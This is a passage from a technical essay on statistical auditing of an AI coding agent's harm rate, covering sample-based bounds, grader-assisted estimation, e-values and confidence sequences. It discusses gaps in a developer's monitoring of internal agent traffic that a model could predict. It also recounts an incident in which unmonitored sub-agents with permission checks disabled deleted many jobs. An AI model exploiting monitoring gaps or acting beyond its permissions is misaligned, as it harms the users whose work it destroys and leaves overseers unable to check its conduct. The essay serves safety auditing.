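The 2% sample was too small to show that the limit was met. Even if reviewers had found no harmful tasks in it, up to 3.00/0.02 = 150 could have gone undetected. Adding the 60 known ones gives 210, which is more than the 200 that the limit allows. The developer could have calculated this after reading the flagged tasks and before reading any others. Raising the review rate at that point is legitimate because the new rate is fixed before anyone has seen the label of an unflagged task.

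### Keeping every case within reach of review

If a random sample of a log contains no harms, the full log could still contain up to about 3/f of them, where f is the share of cases sampled, whatever the log's size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes two automated monitors that Anthropic runs over its employees' use of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes their sampling rates, and the last column below applies the rule to each. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

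| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Harmful cases that could remain if the monitor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from the most common scaffolds | All | 0 |
| Potentially impactful tool calls, from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% | 10 |
| Other responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 58 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1,500 |
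| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 15,000 |

These figures assume random sampling and a monitor that makes no errors. At the lowest rate, one detected case would count as 5,000 cases. Low rates may be enough to catch an agent that misbehaves constantly, but they cannot support a claim that a rare harm is absent.

Some traffic has no chance of being selected. According to Mowshowitz, the monitors skip some non-coding work and steps in which the model uses no tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. Weighting can't correct for this, because no sampled case represents the excluded ones. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. This is the right statistical remedy, provided the chance is large enough to support the safety claim. *Improving our alignment and security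 efforts* (late August 2026) reports that Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

Human reviewers receive only about 50 agent records a week, all selected by the monitors. This is a reasonable way to find bad behaviour but gives no estimate of its rate, because reviewers never read a random sample of the records the monitors did not select.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts an incident from the report that is close to the running example. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that were also unmonitored and had their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes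 the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

Harms that come to light this way are selectively labelled data, because the outcome determines whether a label exists. The developer can count the deleted jobs as one harmful event but can't assign it a sampling weight, because nobody knows how many less obvious deletions went unnoticed. Customer complaints have the same defect. They are still useful if the developer puts all tasks with complaints in one group, reads every task in it, and draws the random sample from the remaining tasks.

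For each task, the developer needs to keep the request, the agent's actions, the agent's version, the monitor's flag, the sampling probability and the result of the draw. The developer needs to record the probability before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise a reviewer can skip a few long or confusing transcripts and later describe the rest as random. If reviewers in the example cannot open 5 of the 3,920 sampled records, a cautious bound requires counting them as harmful. This raises the number of harmful tasks in the sample from one to six and the upper bound from 0.149% to 0.33%.

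Records also have to be kept until someone reads them. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is. A developer that keeps data for 30 days and makes quarterly claims would have to draw and store a sample every month.

### Why a finished log can be audited

The bound of 237 hidden harms requires no assumption about how the log arose. Once the quarter is over, each unflagged task either contains a destructive action or does not, and the only randomness is in which tasks the developer draws. The developer may have moved database tasks to engineers in week three, retrained the agent in week six and ended the quarter early because the results looked good. Such decisions change what the log contains, but the bound remains valid because the developer draws at random from the unflagged tasks in the finished log.

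The sample bounds only the share of harmful tasks in the log. The developer's claim is about the average conditional harm rate, so chance variation in the outcomes adds some uncertainty. With 110 harmful tasks, this variation has a standard deviation of about 10 tasks, compared with about 50 from the sampling.

The developer must not be able to redraw the sample after seeing the result, because that would again let them choose the best of several results. Committing to the random seed in advance prevents this.

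Reviewers don't read the same task twice, so they sample without replacement. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) cites Hoeffding's 1963 proof that the expected value of any continuous convex function of the sample's sum is no larger without replacement than with it. Hoeffding's bound for sampling with replacement therefore remains valid, and a tighter one is usually possible. Sampling without replacement multiplies the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of tasks read and N is the number in the log. This reduces the standard error by 1% when reviewers read 2% of the log and by 29% when they read half. In the running example, the exact calculation lowers the number of possible hidden harms only from 237 to 235.

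A developer whose 2% sample has failed will want to read more, and the bounds in the first table do not allow for that second chance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, provide intervals that do, because all of them contain the true value at once with a stated probability. One of their constructions uses Bayesian tools to obtain a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior being right:

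1. Choose a prior distribution for K, the number of harmful tasks in the pool.
2. After each task that reviewers read, update the distribution by Bayes' rule.
3. For each possible K, divide its prior probability by its current one.
4. Keep every K for which this ratio is below 20.

At the true K, the ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its present value. A nonnegative quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the true K stays in the set throughout with at least 95% probability. This guarantee still holds if the prior is bad, but the set will be wider.

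With a prior spread evenly over 0 to 1,000 hidden harms, finding one harmful task in the 2% sample leaves up to 400 hidden harms possible, so the upper bound is 0.23% instead of 0.149%. If the developer extends the review to 10% of unflagged tasks and has found five harmful ones in total, the bound is 0.11%, which is still too high to support the claim. At 20% with ten found, the bound is 0.09%, which is low enough. Being free to keep reviewing requires many more labels in this example, although a developer who expects few hidden harms could do better with a prior that favours small numbers.

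*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a conversion that also works for other methods. If all N cases averaged m and the first t draws added up to S, the remaining cases would have to average (Nm − S)/(N − t). An analyst can use a method designed for a fixed average to test this changing value at each draw.

### Auditing by amount at stake

So far each task has counted equally. Financial auditors usually care about the amount of money involved, so they have long sampled large accounts more often than small ones. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling in proportion to an error bound, which in accounting is the reported value of an account. It also notes that errors in both elections and accounts are mostly zero or small but occasionally large, which can make approximations based on a standard distribution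 very inaccurate. Losses from a coding agent are probably distributed in the same way.

Suppose permissions cap the possible loss at $100 for 190,000 of the agent's tasks and at $100,000 for the other 10,000. If reviewers read 3,000 tasks chosen uniformly and find no loss, up to 0.1% of tasks could still have caused one. Those could all be tasks with the $100,000 cap, so the upper bound on the average loss is $100 per task. If the reviewers instead make 3,000 draws with probabilities proportional to the caps, about 98% of the draws fall on the expensive tasks. If they again find no loss, the upper bound on the total loss is 0.1% of the sum of the caps, or about $1.02 million. That is $5.10 per task, about 20 times lower than the bound from uniform sampling.

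*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends such audits to samples in which no transaction is drawn twice. The goal is to estimate the misstated fraction of the money in N transactions to a chosen accuracy, at a chosen confidence level. The method weights each draw according to its probability, so it works with any sampling strategy whose probabilities are known. A model that predicts which transactions are wrong can direct the sampling if its predictions are good enough. If their accuracy is unknown, the method instead uses them to correct the estimate.

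### Graders and false positives

A grader is an automated judge, usually a language model, that labels outputs as harmful or not. It can label the whole log cheaply, but when harmful outputs are rare, its mistakes outnumber them.

Suppose the log contains 110 harmful tasks, and the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 99 harmful tasks and 1,999 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are wrong, and the harm rate they imply, 1.05%, is 19 times the true rate. Subtracting the expected false positives would fix this only if the developer knew the false positive rate very precisely. If that rate is 1.1% and the developer believes it is 1.0%, the corrected count is too high by about 225 tasks, which is more than the limit of 200.

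Making the grader stricter reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Anthropic's monitors have a second stage that reduced false positives about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz reports that in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. A harm rate based on what passes such a filter would be too low.

Prediction-powered inference combines the grader's scores with a smaller number of human labels. Let fᵢ be the grader's score for task i. The estimate is

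(1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ.

The first sum covers the whole log. The second estimates the grader's total error from the reviewed tasks, dividing each task's error by its chance of review. On average, task i contributes fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) = Yᵢ, so the grader's errors cancel no matter how large they are. The developer must finalize the scores before seeing the human labels, because a grader tuned on those labels would look more accurate on the reviewed tasks than on the others.

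The correction removes the bias, but it can make the estimate less precise. Under uniform sampling without a grader, the variance is proportional to the number of harmful tasks, which is 110. With the grader, it is proportional to the number of tasks the grader gets wrong, which is 1,999 + 11 = 2,010. Using a grader that is right 99% of the time therefore makes the variance about 18 times larger.

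The remedy is to trust the grader less. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a statistical software library, gives the estimate for a batch of data as

average human label + λ × (average score on unlabelled tasks − average score on labelled tasks),

where λ is a weight that the developer can tune. At λ = 0 the grader has no influence. In this example the best value is about 0.05, and it reduces the variance by only about 4% compared with ignoring the grader. When harm is rare and the grader answers yes or no, the share of variance removed is roughly the share of harms it catches times the share of its flags that are right, here 0.9 × 0.047. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless tasks, 83% of its flags would be right. It would then remove about 75% of the variance, which is worth as much as four times the human labels.

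For monitoring over many batches, GLIDE computes λ only from earlier batches, because a λ tuned on the current batch would depend on the labels it weights. For the first batch, GLIDE suggests λ = 1. This is valid, but with the grader above it would produce the 18-fold variance, and starting at 0 would be better for rare harms. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag et al., 2025) applies the same kind of correction to e-values, a measure of evidence suited to tests that allow repeated checking.

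A grader can also help choose which tasks people read, an approach called active inference. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each task's chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on tasks like it. Suppose reviewers can read 7,920 tasks, as in the running example. If they choose tasks uniformly at random, the standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful tasks is about 52, and applying the correction with the best λ lowers it to about 51. If they read all 2,098 tasks that the grader flags and spend the remaining labels on a random sample of the others, it falls to about 19. This mediocre grader is therefore much more useful for choosing what reviewers read than for replacing them. A learning algorithm can update the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, as long as it records each probability before the draw.

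None of this corrects errors in the human labels, which the method assumes are true. Anthropic acknowledged in its August post that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed training environments as false positives when automated monitors had flagged them correctly. Mistakes in the other direction can inflate the estimate, because each unflagged task labelled harmful counts as 50. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks harmful, they will produce about four false harms in the 3,920 unflagged tasks, adding about 200 tasks to the estimate, which is enough to reach the limit by itself. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label in the random sample, and should also reread a random selection of the tasks labelled harmless so that errors in both directions are corrected.

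### The unlogged contractor traffic

Anthropic's report includes a case in which a safety control and its logging failed together. The company runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models to provide human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, and about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

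The flag count on those platforms would have been zero for eleven months, just as if there had been no misuse. Zero flags are evidence about misuse only if the monitor was running, and the flag log could not show whether it was.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the model (red-teaming). Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

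Despite the number of messages, the review supports only a narrow conclusion. If the 30 came from the flagged 378 and none was concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still be concerning at the 95% confidence level. This group deserves closer review because, as the report acknowledges, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Reading all 378 would have taken a few days and removed the uncertainty.

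The transcripts that staff read also can't show what Sonnet 5 missed, because the model had flagged all of them. A random sample of the unflagged exchanges would help, but showing that fewer than 100 harmful exchanges were hidden among 133 million would take a sample of about 3%, or 4 million exchanges, with no harmful ones in it. For misuse this rare, it makes more sense to test the grader on conversations known to be harmful and measure how many it misses, even though real attackers may write differently. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained contact, whereas most of these conversations were short.

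Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. Its February risk report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a random sample of the traffic it did consider could not have included these exchanges. To catch such a gap, the coding agent's developer can compare the number of tasks in the log with a count from a system that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as billing. The developer can also test every route by which customers reach the agent by sending a harmless command that the monitor should flag and checking that the flag arrives in the log.

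## Testing a harm rate against a limit at any time

Suppose reviewers label every task correctly as it comes in. The developer still wants to check the results each Monday and file the safety case as soon as the results are good enough. A test structured as a running bet allows this and keeps the chance of a false assurance at or below 5%, however often the developer looks.

### A bet against "unsafe"

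Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that every task has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The gambler bets on half that rate. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by the outcome's probability at a rate of 0.0005, divided by its probability at the limit of 0.001:

- A harmless task multiplies the money by (1 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.001), or about 1.0005.
- A harmful task multiplies it by 0.0005/0.001, or 1/2.

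If the chance of harm is exactly 0.001, the expected multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Turning $1 into $20 would therefore be surprising if the chance of harm were 0.001 or more, so the gambler's money measures the evidence that it is lower. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods of this kind and traces the idea to Jean Ville's work in 1939.

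If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's money is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the history, is no larger than its present value. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the tested hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when one stops. Any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process.

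Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a series of e-values need not be an e-process, because someone could wait for a large e-value and stop there. Suppose the developer starts again with $1 every Monday and makes a bet that, if the agent's harm rate is at the limit, pays $20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Each week's payoff is an e-value, but the chance of at least one $20 payoff in 13 weeks is 49%. Carrying the money over from week to week avoids this problem.

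### Why looking early does no harm

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 0.05, the developer can check the evidence after every task and declare the agent safe once it reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting the first time the money reaches 1/α and keeps whatever is there. The decision to stop uses only the history, so the expected amount after n tasks is still at most 1. After n tasks, the gambler holds at least 1/α if the money ever reached 1/α, and at least 0 otherwise. The expected amount is therefore at least (1/α) × P(the money reached 1/α within n tasks). Since the expected amount is also at most 1, that probability is at most α. This holds for every n, so it also holds if the betting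 never ends.

The proof requires only that each task's expected multiplier, given the history, is at most 1. Before a task begins, the developer may send other database work to engineers, retrain the agent or change the size of the bet. None of these choices can make the bet favourable as long as the task's chance of harm is still at least 0.001.

The proof fails if the developer chooses which tasks to count based on their outcomes. If the developer drops every harmful task as unrepresentative, the evidence reaches 20 after about 5,990 harmless tasks, whatever the agent's true harm rate. Slow labeling can have the same effect by accident. Reviewers may clear a harmless task in a minute but spend three weeks investigating a suspected deletion, so the finished labels will understate the harm rate. The developer should therefore add tasks in the order they arrived and wait for any missing label.

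### Certification and alarms

The certification null is the hypothesis that the system is unsafe, which here means that the conditional harm rate is at or above the limit in every task. The developer must reject this null to support a safety claim, and the bet above tests it. The alarm null is the hypothesis that the system is still within its limit, and rejecting it raises an alarm.

To raise an alarm when the harm rate exceeds the limit of 1 per 1,000, the developer bets on a higher rate. If the bet is on 2 per 1,000, each harmful task doubles the evidence and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.998/0.999. For an agent that stays within the limit, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can run this test alongside the certification test, each with its own 5% error level, because the alarm test limits false alarms and the certification test limits false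 assurances.

An alarm that stays silent doesn't show that the agent is safe. An agent with a harm rate of 1.3 per 1,000 is 30% over the limit and causes about 260 harmful events in a quarter. The alarm just described has a better than even chance of never going off for this agent, because a bet on 2 per 1,000 loses money in the long run unless the true rate is above about 1.44. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bet that always returns exactly the stake, which is a valid e-value for any hypothesis but never produces evidence against one.

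Some published monitoring methods are alarms, such as E-valuator, which is described in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). It follows a verifier's scores as a language model works through a task and flags the run once the evidence of failure is strong enough. This limits how often it flags runs that are going well, but not how many failing runs it misses. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes pass-or-fail checks on whether a system's stated uncertainty matches its errors. The simplest check passes a system whenever it finds no significant mismatch, so a developer could pass by collecting less data. In one illustration, the same curve of results lies inside the acceptance bounds for 50 samples but outside those for 500.

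Even a test of the right hypothesis is often inconclusive. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a treatment that raised the success rate by 3 percentage points when only a gain of at least 10 would have been worthwhile. In trials with up to 300 patients per group, the test rejected the hypothesis "the gain is at least 10 points" 53.5% of the time. It was inconclusive in the remaining trials, although the treatment was just as inadequate.

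A certificate does not guarantee that the risk is still below the limit. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use this kind of test to decide how much safety margin a robot needs. They stress that rejecting the hypothesis "the risk was too high at every step" shows only that the risk was low enough at some past step. In their example with simulated stock prices, the risk for a certified loss threshold later rose above the limit again.

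The coding agent's developer wants to make a claim about the average conditional harm rate. If the bet stays the same throughout, the 5% guarantee also covers that average, from the first task up to any point at which the evidence is 20 or more. A claim about the whole quarter therefore requires evidence of at least 20 at the end of the quarter, even if the evidence passed 20 in week two. Bets that change need more care, as do intervals for a harm rate that changes over time, which the next section covers.

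### What the freedom to stop costs

Each harmless task adds ln(0.9995/0.999) = 0.0005004 to the logarithm of the evidence, so reaching ln(20) = 2.996 takes about 5,990 tasks without harm. Each harmful event subtracts ln(2) = 0.693, which takes about 1,386 more harmless tasks to offset. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs only 2,995 tasks if there are no events, or 4,742 if the plan allows for one. The test of the robot's safety margin also needs more data than a fixed sample would. With a risk limit of 10%, Trakas and colleagues need 62 clean steps in a row instead of 29.

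The developer could match the fixed-sample figure by betting everything on a harm rate of zero. Each harmless task then multiplies the evidence by 1/0.999, so it reaches 20 after 2,995 tasks. This is equivalent to the rule of three, since (1/0.999)ⁿ ≥ 20 is the same condition as 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. But the first harmful event multiplies the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero however many harmless tasks follow. An agent with a harm rate of 0.5 per 1,000, half the limit, would complete 2,995 tasks without a harmful event only 22% of the time.

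*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) explains that any fixed-sample test can be written as an all-or-nothing bet. For example, the plan that allows one event is a bet that pays 20 if 4,742 tasks contain at most one harmful event and nothing otherwise. The half-rate bet needs more tasks because it also puts some money on records with several events and on every other stopping time.

The best bet depends on the agent's true harm rate. In the running example, the agent causes 160 harmful events in 200,000 tasks, or 0.8 per 1,000. The half-rate bet turns $1 into $0.00002 on this record, because it loses money on average whenever the true rate is above about 0.72 per 1,000. A bet on 0.8 per 1,000 turns $1 into $74, which is enough to certify the agent.

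| Rate bet on, per 1,000 | Tasks needed without harm | Extra tasks per event | Average tasks if the true rate is 0.1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,987 | 1,386 | 6,950 | 19,500 | May never pass |
| 0.8 | 14,966 | 1,116 | 16,800 | 33,800 | 139,000 |

For an agent with a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000, the 0.8 bet has about an 80% chance of reaching 20 within the quarter. A single test at the end of the quarter would pass the same agent about 90% of the time.

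The developer has to choose bets before seeing the outcomes, but can choose more than one. Putting 50 cents on each of the two bets gives $37 on the running example's record. On a record with no events, the combined bet needs about 7,150 tasks, compared with 5,987 for the half-rate bet alone. Trakas and colleagues split the stake among several bets for the same reason.

A poor bet delays certification but doesn't make a false assurance more likely. Sokolova and Sokolov varied the bet in simulations of a trial that compared success rates of 45% and 30%. The chance of detecting the difference rose from 12% with the most timid bet to 72% with the best one, then fell to 59% with the most aggressive. The false positive rate stayed below the target of 2.5% throughout.

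A developer who can commit to a schedule of looks at the data can use a group sequential design, which can have more statistical power than an e-process. These designs, which are standard in clinical trials, set a stricter threshold for each planned look so that the total error stays at the chosen level. With 20 planned looks, such a design detected the difference in 86.1% of the simulated trials, compared with 72.3% for the e-process. Sokolova and Sokolov report that the e-process does better when someone looks after every pair of patients, with a detection rate of 75% compared with 10% for the group sequential design. But the group sequential design in that comparison had a false positive rate of 4.3%, well above the intended 2.5%, so the result is weak evidence of how a properly calibrated one would perform.

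### Combining evidence

If one audit yields an e-value of 4 and a second audit on new tasks yields an e-value of 6, the combined e-value is 24. Multiplying is valid because the second bet is fair given everything that happened in the first audit. This holds even if the developer ran the second audit only because the first looked promising.

Ordinary p-values do not allow testing at any time. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a promising p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. The usual ways of combining two p-values no longer apply, because they assume that both trials take place whatever the first one shows. Even if the boss decides not to continue, the original p-value is invalid if a different result would have led the boss to continue.

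Multiplying e-values requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results. If two graders label the same 5,000 tasks and each set of labels gives an e-value of 5, multiplying them to get 25 would count the same tasks twice. The developer can average them instead, which gives 5. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so it stays at or below 1 however strongly the e-values depend on each other. The developer has to set the weights in the average before seeing the results. Multiplying and averaging both assume that the e-values test the same hypothesis, which becomes doubtful when the agent changes between audits.

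Another way to combine e-values is to use them to test many claims. Suppose the developer wants to list the customers, out of 40, for whom the agent's harm rate is below the limit. If each customer gets a separate 5% test, up to 5% of the customers above the limit could end up on the list, and they could make up most of it if few customers are below the limit. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong entries in such a list. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a procedure called e-BH that keeps this rate at or below α:

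1. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα).
3. List the k claims with the largest e-values.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. If the list has R entries, each wrong entry makes up 1/R of it and has an e-value of at least K/(Rα), so its share of the list is at most α/K times its e-value. The expected e-value for a false claim is at most 1, so each false claim contributes at most α/K to the expected wrong share of the list, and all of them together contribute at most α.

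Suppose each customer has 5,000 tasks and the developer bets everything on zero harm. A customer with no harmful events then has an e-value of 149, and all the others have 0. With K = 40 and α = 0.05, the developer can list k customers if the k-th largest e-value is at least 800/k, so it can list all the customers with clean records as long as there are at least six. An agent with a true rate of 0.1 per 1,000 would have about 24 such customers. The simplest way to limit the chance of any wrong entry to 5% is to give each customer a 40th of the error level, but that would require an e-value of 800, and no customer would qualify.

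The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controls the false discovery rate, but it uses p-values and needs an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. Under arbitrary dependence, its false discovery rate can be higher by a factor of roughly ln K, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). That factor is 3.7 for 40 customers, whose results are unlikely to be independent because they all share one agent. e-BH needs no such assumption, but *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it misses claims it could have accepted. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on this work to control errors when automated auditors report new behaviours in a model.

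### Choosing the error level afterwards

With evidence of 74, the developer may want to report that the agent passed at an error level of 1/74, or 1.4%, instead of the planned 5%. Doing the same with a p-value is a well-known mistake, and Grünwald shows its consequences when the strength of the evidence determines how drastic an action someone takes.

Grünwald's example is a vaccination campaign, but the numbers also fit a release decision. Suppose the developer accepts an expected loss of $1,000 if the agent is in fact unsafe. In that case, a limited release would lose $20,000, a general release $100,000, and a release without human approval of commands $500,000. A natural rule is to choose the boldest release for which the p-value times the loss is at most $1,000. This means a limited release at p ≤ 0.05, a general one at p ≤ 0.01 and an unsupervised one at p ≤ 0.002. If the agent is exactly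 at the limit and the p-value is exact, the expected loss is

0.04 × $20,000 + 0.008 × $100,000 + 0.002 × $500,000 = $2,600.

This is 2.6 times the accepted amount, and Grünwald proves that adding options can raise it without limit. If the data also influence which options come up for discussion, the expected loss in a similar example is 3 times the accepted amount.

With an e-value E, the developer chooses the broadest release whose loss is at most E × $1,000. The expected loss is then at most $1,000, because the expected value of E is at most 1. This bound holds for any number of release options, even if someone proposes them after seeing the data. An e-value of 74 would allow the limited release, but the general release would require at least 100.

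The guarantee applies to the expected loss, so agents passing "at 1.4%" may be wrongly passed more than 1.4% of the time. The developer must also use the e-value at the time of the decision. If it reached 110 in week nine and has since fallen to 74, the developer must use 74. The developer can use the earlier peak only for a threshold fixed in advance.

### Should the stopping rule matter at all?

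Many Bayesians think the problem is misconceived. Suppose a developer records 3 harmful events in 9,000 tasks. If the harm rate is p, the probability of the observed sequence is p³(1 − p)⁸⁹⁹⁷, whether the developer planned on 9,000 tasks or stopped because the results looked good. Bayes' rule uses only this probability and the prior, so the conclusion should be the same in both cases. On this view, what the developer would have done with other data is irrelevant, and a method should not depend on it.

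Chugg and colleagues illustrate this point with a well-known story. A statistician analyses an engineer's voltage readings, then learns that the voltmeter cannot read above 10 and says the analysis must change, although no reading came near 10. The engineer has a second meter for high voltages, so the original analysis stands. The next day the engineer finds that the second meter was broken during the experiment, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. The engineer is astounded, because the readings have not changed.

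The objection is right about what Bayes' rule requires, but a Bayesian conclusion that ignores the stopping rule depends on the prior. Suppose the developer starts by treating every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and stops once the probability that the rate is below the limit reaches 95%. That happens after 2,994 tasks with no events or 4,741 tasks with one. Each number is one less than the corresponding fixed sample size, so the developer is in effect extending a fixed-sample test each time the agent fails it. As before, each extension gives an agent whose harm rate is at the limit another chance to pass wrongly.

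The developer's 95% would be accurate on average over agents whose harm rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. But half of those agents would cause harm in more than half their tasks. Agents that developers submit for certification probably have rates much closer to the limit, where this prior gives the least protection. More generally, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) find in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that resistance to optional stopping can break down when analysts use default or convenient priors, as they do in most practical applications of Bayesian hypothesis tests.

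Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data. A rule that stopped when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5%, using a standard default prior, gave false positives in 13.5% of trials where the treatment did nothing. Testing an ordinary p-value at every look gave 14.8%, against a target of 2.5%. Raising the Bayesian threshold to about 99.8% cut false positives to 2.0%, but the rule then detected a real benefit in only 68.8% of trials, slightly fewer than the e-process.

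A Bayesian can keep both the prior and the error guarantee by using the prior to divide the stake. The developer spreads the initial $1 over many harm rates below the limit, in proportion to how plausible each one seems. If the agent is unsafe, every one of these bets is fair or unfavourable, so their total is too. That total is a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data. Here the two hypotheses are the developer's prior and a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, warn that Bayes factors in general are e-values only on average over a prior on the tested hypothesis. This one is an e-value for every harm rate at or above the limit, because the limit itself is the worst case. Its value doesn't depend on why the developer stopped, as the Bayesian wanted, and a badly chosen prior only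 slows certification.

Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2026 allows both approaches in drug trials, according to Sokolova and Sokolov. A trial can adjust a Bayesian threshold until it meets a conventional error rate, or it can interpret the posterior probability directly if the prior accurately summarises what is known. The 5% guarantee doesn't require a developer and an outside reviewer to agree on such a prior, which may be hard for a new coding agent.

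## Keeping a running interval for a changing harm rate

The test in the previous section shows only whether the evidence against one limit is strong enough. A developer who checks the agent every Monday usually also wants to know how high the harm rate could be. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that even one of them misses its target, so the developer can report whichever interval is current when they stop.

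Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace confidence sequences back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Ramdas points out in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)* that if an analyst keeps computing ordinary 95% intervals forever, some of the intervals are certain to contradict each other.

### Keep every rate that the test has not rejected

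The gambler in the previous section bet against a harm rate of 0.001. Now suppose the gambler plays a separate game against every possible rate between 0 and 1, starting each with $1. After each task, the interval consists of all the rates for which the gambler has less than $20 in that rate's game.

If the agent's true rate is constant, the interval can exclude it only if the gambler turns $1 into $20 in the one fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%. The other games don't affect this probability, so testing infinitely many rates needs no correction.

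Suppose the gambler bets on half of m in each game. After n tasks with k harmful ones, the game against m holds about (1/2)ᵏ × e^(mn/2) dollars. Setting this equal to 20 gives the upper end of the interval:

m = 2 × (ln 20 + k × ln 2)/n.

With no harmful tasks, the interval's upper limit falls to 1 in 1,000 after about 5,990 tasks. The half-rate test certifies the agent at the same point because the test and the interval come from the same calculation.

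### Three constructions

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, develop this approach for any outcome between 0 and 1, which could be a severity score instead of a yes or no. The money in the game against m is

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)),

where λᵢ is the size of the bet on case i. It must be predictable, and small enough that the money never becomes negative. Positive bets win if the true rate is above m, and negative bets win if it is below. For a two-sided interval, the gambler puts half the stake on each direction and drops m when either half reaches $20. Their recommended bet size is √(2 ln(2/α)/(σ̂² t ln(t + 1))), where σ̂² estimates the variance from earlier cases, with a cap to prevent ruin. At one of their suggested caps, the boldest bet that the rate is below m is exactly the half-rate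 bet. In their simulations, betting improved most on older methods when the data had low variance and were asymmetric, as records of rare harms are.

Howard and colleagues give a formula that needs no search over m. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their 95% empirical-Bernstein sequence is

observed average ± [1.7 √(V(ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13]/t.

V is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and the average of the outcomes before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. "Empirical" means the width depends on the variation in the data rather than on a variance assumed beforehand. When harm is rare, V is close to the number of harmful tasks.

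Both of these guarantees hold at every sample size. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give up that exactness for a method that also works on outcomes without a known maximum. Their basic interval is

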